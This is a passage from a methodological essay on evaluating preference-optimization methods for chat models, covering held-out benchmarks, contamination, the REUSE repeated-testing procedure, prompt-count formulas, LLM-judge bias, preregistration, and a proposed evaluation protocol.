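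HREF, which uses human-written prompts, is the unseen counterpart of AlpacaEval 2 for chat. On AlpacaEval 2, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model beats Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model of the same size by 34.0 to 25.8, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). On HREF it loses by 32.7 to 38.5. The Tulu 3 team thinks the two benchmarks may contain different kinds of instruction. HREF's judge could also matter, since it is a Llama 3.1 model and LLM judges tend to favour models like themselves. Selection bias could hardly explain more than a point or two of this 14-point reversal.

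OLMo 2's developers, who train base models, were stricter and didn't run their four held-out benchmarks until they had released the models. They report that gains on the development benchmarks largely carried over, and their table supports this. The 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 8.0 points higher than the previous OLMo model of the same size on the six development benchmarks, and 11.5 points higher on three of the held-out ones. The fourth, GSM8K, was only partly held out, because the developers took 200 of its 1,319 problems for development when they noticed that their model was poor at mathematics. They reported results only on the other 1,119.

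A benchmark held out in one project may not stay held out in later ones. GPQA and AGIEval were unseen for Tulu 3, but *Olmo 3* (2025) includes both in its regular suite for chat models and holds out a different benchmark for long documents. *OPEN-1B* (2026) keeps all ten of OLMo 2's benchmarks under the same two headings, with four of them as held out. That makes the models easy to compare, but published scores on those four have had many chances to influence which training methods people copy. It makes sense for each paper to declare which benchmarks it held out, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* urges.

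A single paper can also divide one pool of prompts between development and final testing. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), on models that write drawing programs, uses 150 items for development and 945 for the final test. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), on translation, plans to use 420 items for development and 180 for the headline score. The first division suits preference optimization better. A small development set can rule out bad configurations because they are often many points worse than good ones, but the final comparison needs more prompts because it is usually between two methods a few points apart. On 180 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.7 points.

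### Private and renewed prompts

The Ongiini team plans to publish the 180 items along with the rest and ask developers not to look at them. Keeping prompts private is safer, because training on public test items can make scores meaningless. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small language models deliberately trained on nine of the ten benchmarks in a public collection. One model scored above 95% on benchmarks it had seen and 8.8% on the one left out.

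Keeping test prompts secret doesn't prevent selection bias, as the private testing on Chatbot Arena showed. New prompts address both selection bias and contamination until people start reusing them. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* takes its evaluation items only from sources dated January to mid-July 2026, so a model whose training data ends earlier can't have been trained on them. Chat benchmarks are easier to renew than most others because an LLM judge doesn't need an answer key.

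The simplest way to use new prompts is to score one finished configuration of each method once, so that ordinary confidence intervals are valid. They stop being valid when a researcher sees a disappointing score, changes the method and tests it on the same prompts again, as most researchers will want to do.

### REUSE: testing more than once

Thresholdout and the Ladder allow repeated tests by hiding part of the score, but their guarantees are too weak to be useful with 805 prompts. In September 2026, Sun and colleagues proposed REUSE, which reveals even less. With pass/fail scores, where a pass could mean beating the reference answer, it works as follows:

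1. The researcher develops a new configuration on separate data and submits it.
2. A script runs the new configuration and the current best one on the same hidden prompts. It counts the prompts that only the new one passes, $n_+$, and those that only the old one passes, $n_-$. It ignores the rest.
3. If the two are equally good, each of the $M = n_+ + n_-$ disagreements is like a coin toss. The script calculates the chance of a result at least this favourable to the new configuration,
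$$P\big(\text{Bin}(M, \tfrac12) \ge n_+\big).$$
4. If that chance is below a limit, the new configuration replaces the old one. Sun and colleagues call this a promotion.
5. The researcher learns whether there was a promotion, and nothing else.

The limit comes from an error budget α, which is the accepted chance that even one promotion in the whole search is a mistake. At test $t$, after $p$ promotions and with $K$ candidates per test, each candidate gets

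$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

The sign test in step 3 uses δ/2 as its limit, and the lower bound on the size of the gain uses the other δ/2. The binomial coefficient and $K^p$ count the possible histories, which are the ways $p$ promotions could have fallen among the earlier tests and candidates. As with the earlier bound for yes-or-no feedback, the test is valid within each history, and the error probabilities across all histories, candidates and tests add up to at most α.

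The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the share of prompts on which the two configurations disagree. At win rates near 50%, the correlation of 0.8 used in earlier examples means 10% disagreement. A figure of 30% means a correlation of 0.4, which seems plausible for two different methods with randomly sampled answers. With 805 prompts, one candidate per test and a 5% error budget, the results are:

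| Test | Limit δ | Smallest gain, 30% disagreement | Smallest gain, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0125 | 6.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Twentieth, after three promotions | 0.000000006 | 12.1 points | 7.0 points |

The formula is an approximation. On the first test, with 30% disagreement, the new configuration has to win at least 141 of 242 disagreements, a lead of 5.0 points. A configuration that is truly 6.2 points better will do this about three times in four. Submitting all 16 configurations of a grid at once raises the smallest detectable gain on the first test to 7.6 points, so it is better to pick one on development data and submit only that one.

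Graded scores need a different version of REUSE. The sign test only counts wins, so a configuration could pass by being slightly better on most prompts and much worse on a few, even if its average was lower. The version for graded scores requires every score to lie between 0 and 1, so MT-Bench users would have to rescale their grades. It subtracts a margin from the average difference between the two configurations and promotes the new one only if the result is above zero. The margin depends on how widely the differences vary. If they vary as much as pass/fail scores with 30% disagreement, the first test requires a lead of 7.1 points instead of 5.0. Neither version covers the length-controlled win rate, and the earlier guarantees don't cover it either.

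Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on predicting types of forest cover from terrain data. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier, and the researchers measured the real gains on 50,000 further cases. The table shows the results of 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation cases. A false promotion is one that brought no real improvement.

| Rule for accepting a change | Real improvement | Promotions per run | False promotions, all runs | Overstatement of the gain |
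|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 points |
| Ordinary paired test at 5% | 6.45 points | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 points |
| The same test at 5% divided by 1,600 comparisons | 2.35 points | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 points |

REUSE made no false promotions, but simply accepting the highest score produced an equally good final classifier and overstated its total gain by less than half a point. An ordinary paired test already prevented most of the false promotions. REUSE adds better evidence for each step, but its estimates of the gain are conservative. In a follow-up with ten new runs, it could guarantee an average total gain of only 0.7 points when the real gain was 6.4.

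REUSE also benefited from 20,000 development cases. In the follow-up, it used them to screen changes and tested only about four candidates per run on the evaluation set. A variant that tested one candidate in every round promoted only one per run. The lesson for preference optimization is to search on development prompts and rarely test on hidden ones. A 12-point threshold would stop almost any search among DPO variants.

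### How many prompts a comparison needs

For one ordinary comparison between two fixed models, the number of prompts needed to detect a true gain of Δ is

$$n = (z_{\alpha} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\frac{d - \Delta^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Power is the chance of detecting the gain if it exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. Detecting 2 points at 30% disagreement therefore takes 7.85 × 0.2996 / 0.0004, or about 5,900 prompts. If the paper makes 16 comparisons, dividing the 5% among them raises 1.96 to 2.96 and the number of prompts to 10,800.

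| True gain | 10% disagreement | 30% disagreement | 30%, corrected for 16 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 23,500 | 43,200 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 5,900 | 10,800 |
| 5 points | 310 | 930 | 1,700 |

AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts are enough to detect a gain of 5.4 points if the two systems being compared get different verdicts on 30% of prompts, or 3.1 points if they differ on 10%. In its main experiment, *LSC-DPO* reports length-controlled win rates 3.5 points above DPO's with one model and 4.9 points above with the other, but the table gives no intervals. By the formula for raw win rates, the 95% interval around a lead would be ±3.8 points at 30% disagreement and ±2.2 at 10%. Whether the 3.5-point lead could be chance therefore depends on the disagreement rate, which anyone with the saved verdicts could calculate.

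Some of the disagreement comes from random sampling of answers. When the Olmo 3 team evaluated each of 14 models three times, the standard deviation of a model's AlpacaEval score averaged 1.24 points. Generating several answers to each prompt and averaging the verdicts reduces this part of the noise without new prompts. This takes more compute, however, and evaluation already used 10 to 20% of the computing budget while the team was developing its 7-billion-parameter recipe.

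Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs of the same method. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, a comparison using one run per method and 5,900 prompts has a 24% chance of detecting a method that is 2 points better on average, down from 80% without that variation. Using five runs of each method raises the chance to 55%.

Adding prompts doesn't remove a judge's bias, and can make a false lead more likely to be statistically significant. Suppose two methods are equally good, but the judge's bias toward the new one's style adds 3 points to its score difference. With 805 prompts and 30% disagreement, this false lead is significant 34% of the time. With 5,900 prompts, it is significant 99% of the time, because the estimate converges on the biased difference of 3 points instead of the true difference of zero.

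A fixed open-weight judge stays available because anyone can download its weights. Nobody can now rerun the version of GPT-4 Turbo that scored SimPO on Arena-Hard, but HREF's judge, Llama 3.1 70B, will still be usable in ten years. The Tulu 3 team chose it because it agreed with people more often than the other judges they tried. The complete HREF procedure matched the majority of human raters 69.4% of the time, while people agreed with one another 67% of the time. However, anyone can also study an open-weight judge to find answers that exploit it.

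A second judge can reveal only biases that it doesn't share with the first, so human raters are a better check. But if human raters disagree with the judge on 30% of 200 comparisons, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of 3.9 points, so a sample this small can reveal only a large bias.

### Reporting the search

Separate test prompts don't correct for unequal tuning, because real gains from a longer search also show up on those prompts. Researchers have to give the baseline an equal search and publish the score of every configuration they tried. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) took its baseline scores from SimPO and other papers and compared them with four versions of its own method. The best version scored 26.6 on AlpacaEval 2 in the Llama-3-Base setup, compared with 22.0 for SimPO. Much of that lead may be real, but the baselines came from other people's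 training runs and searches, and the best of four equally good versions would score up to 1.6 points too high by chance.

A table of all the scores also lets readers see how much each method depends on searching. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed plotting the expected best development score against the number of configurations tried. In one of their examples, logistic regression was better for up to ten configurations, and a neural network was better beyond that. For a small grid, one can average the best score over all subsets of each size. The three SimPO learning rates mentioned in the first section scored 38.8, 44.6 and 53.7, so the expected best score is 45.7 after trying one at random, 50.7 after trying two, and 53.7 after trying all three.

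Selection bias makes a curve of performance against search budget too optimistic at large budgets. Zhang and colleagues designed a procedure called SIREN to estimate performance on fresh prompts at each budget. It freezes a shortlist of configurations for each budget, repeatedly splits a separate pool of prompts in two, uses one part to weight the configurations and the other to score them, and averages the results. It also produces confidence bands that hold for all budgets together.

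The choice of τ matters in SIREN, which makes its weights proportional to $\exp(\text{score}/\tau)$, with scores between 0 and 1. The main experiments use τ = 1, which would give SimPO's three learning rates weights of 31%, 33% and 36%. The reported figure would then be about 46.1, almost a plain average, although anyone using the method would pick the configuration that scored 53.7. A τ of 0.01 would put nearly all the weight on the best configuration, but the theory requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, so a small τ needs more prompts.

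Preregistration deals with choices that never appear in a table of configurations. Researchers post a dated plan that names the main comparison, metric, judge and number of runs, and they label anything else as exploratory. Readers can then see what the researchers would have done if the data had come out differently, which is the question Gelman and Loken raised. Preregistration also reduces the correction for multiple tests. In the earlier example, a paper with one main comparison needs 5,900 prompts instead of 10,800.

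Preregistration is easier to cheat on in machine learning than in psychology. A psychologist has to recruit participants before seeing any results, but anyone can run AlpacaEval 2 in secret and write the plan afterwards. Preregistration is therefore much more convincing when researchers register the plan before the final prompts exist.

### The case for tuning openly on the test set

Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should be free to tune on the test set if they disclose it and tune all methods equally. The practice is already common. PyTorch's official ImageNet example keeps whichever checkpoint scores best on the data used for reporting, and the developers of the language models BERT and RoBERTa chose models using the same development sets on which they reported scores. A strict ban encourages researchers to hide such tuning. In the experiments described earlier, equal tuning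 on the test set raised scores by less than two points on average and almost never changed the models' ranking.

I agree about disclosure, but the rest of the argument is weak when applied to preference optimization. Fregonara and colleagues list adaptive search and reuse by many groups as limitations, and DPO research involves both. The earlier objection to rankings averaged over 30 runs also applies. Equal treatment is also hard when baseline scores come from older papers.

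Preference optimization researchers don't need to tune on the test set, because chat prompts have no labels to withhold and preference datasets contain plenty of spare prompts for tuning. The usual excuse for doing so applied to ImageNet, whose organizers often withheld the official test labels, so researchers had to tune and report on the same labelled images.

### A protocol for one paper

Suppose a group wants to know whether its new loss beats DPO when both start from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model and train on UltraFeedback. The following protocol is within reach of most groups that publish such papers:

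1. Set aside 500 training prompts for development. Keep the 1,961 prompts of the evaluation split for the final test, and score nothing on them yet.
2. Post a dated plan. It names the comparison with DPO as the only main test, an open-weight judge and its exact instructions, the sampling temperature, and how much longer than DPO's the new method's answers may be.
3. Start 16 configurations of each method. Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings become useful after 20 to 30% of training, so stop the worst 12 after a quarter of the run and finish the other four. If the best value is at the edge of a range, extend the range for both methods.
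4. Choose one configuration per method by its win rate on the development prompts, and retrain it with five new seeds.
5. Score the ten resulting models on the final prompts, once. Report the average lead with an interval that covers both prompts and seeds.
6. Rescore the saved answers with a second judge from another developer, and ask people to compare 200 pairs. Run AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard once, so that readers can compare the results with older papers.
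7. Publish the scores of all 32 configurations and every verdict.

Training takes the equivalent of 24 full runs, with seven for each of the two searches and ten at the end. Two ordinary grids of 16 runs each would take 32. The main judge gives about 40,000 verdicts, compared with about 26,000 for tuning both methods on AlpacaEval 2.

If training runs have a standard deviation of one point, this design has an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 2.7 points at 10% disagreement, or 3.9 points at 30%. It can reliably detect a lead as large as SimPO's 6.4 points, but not the leads of a point or less that many recent papers report. A group that revises its method after a disappointing result needs new prompts for the next final test, because it has already seen its scores on the old ones.
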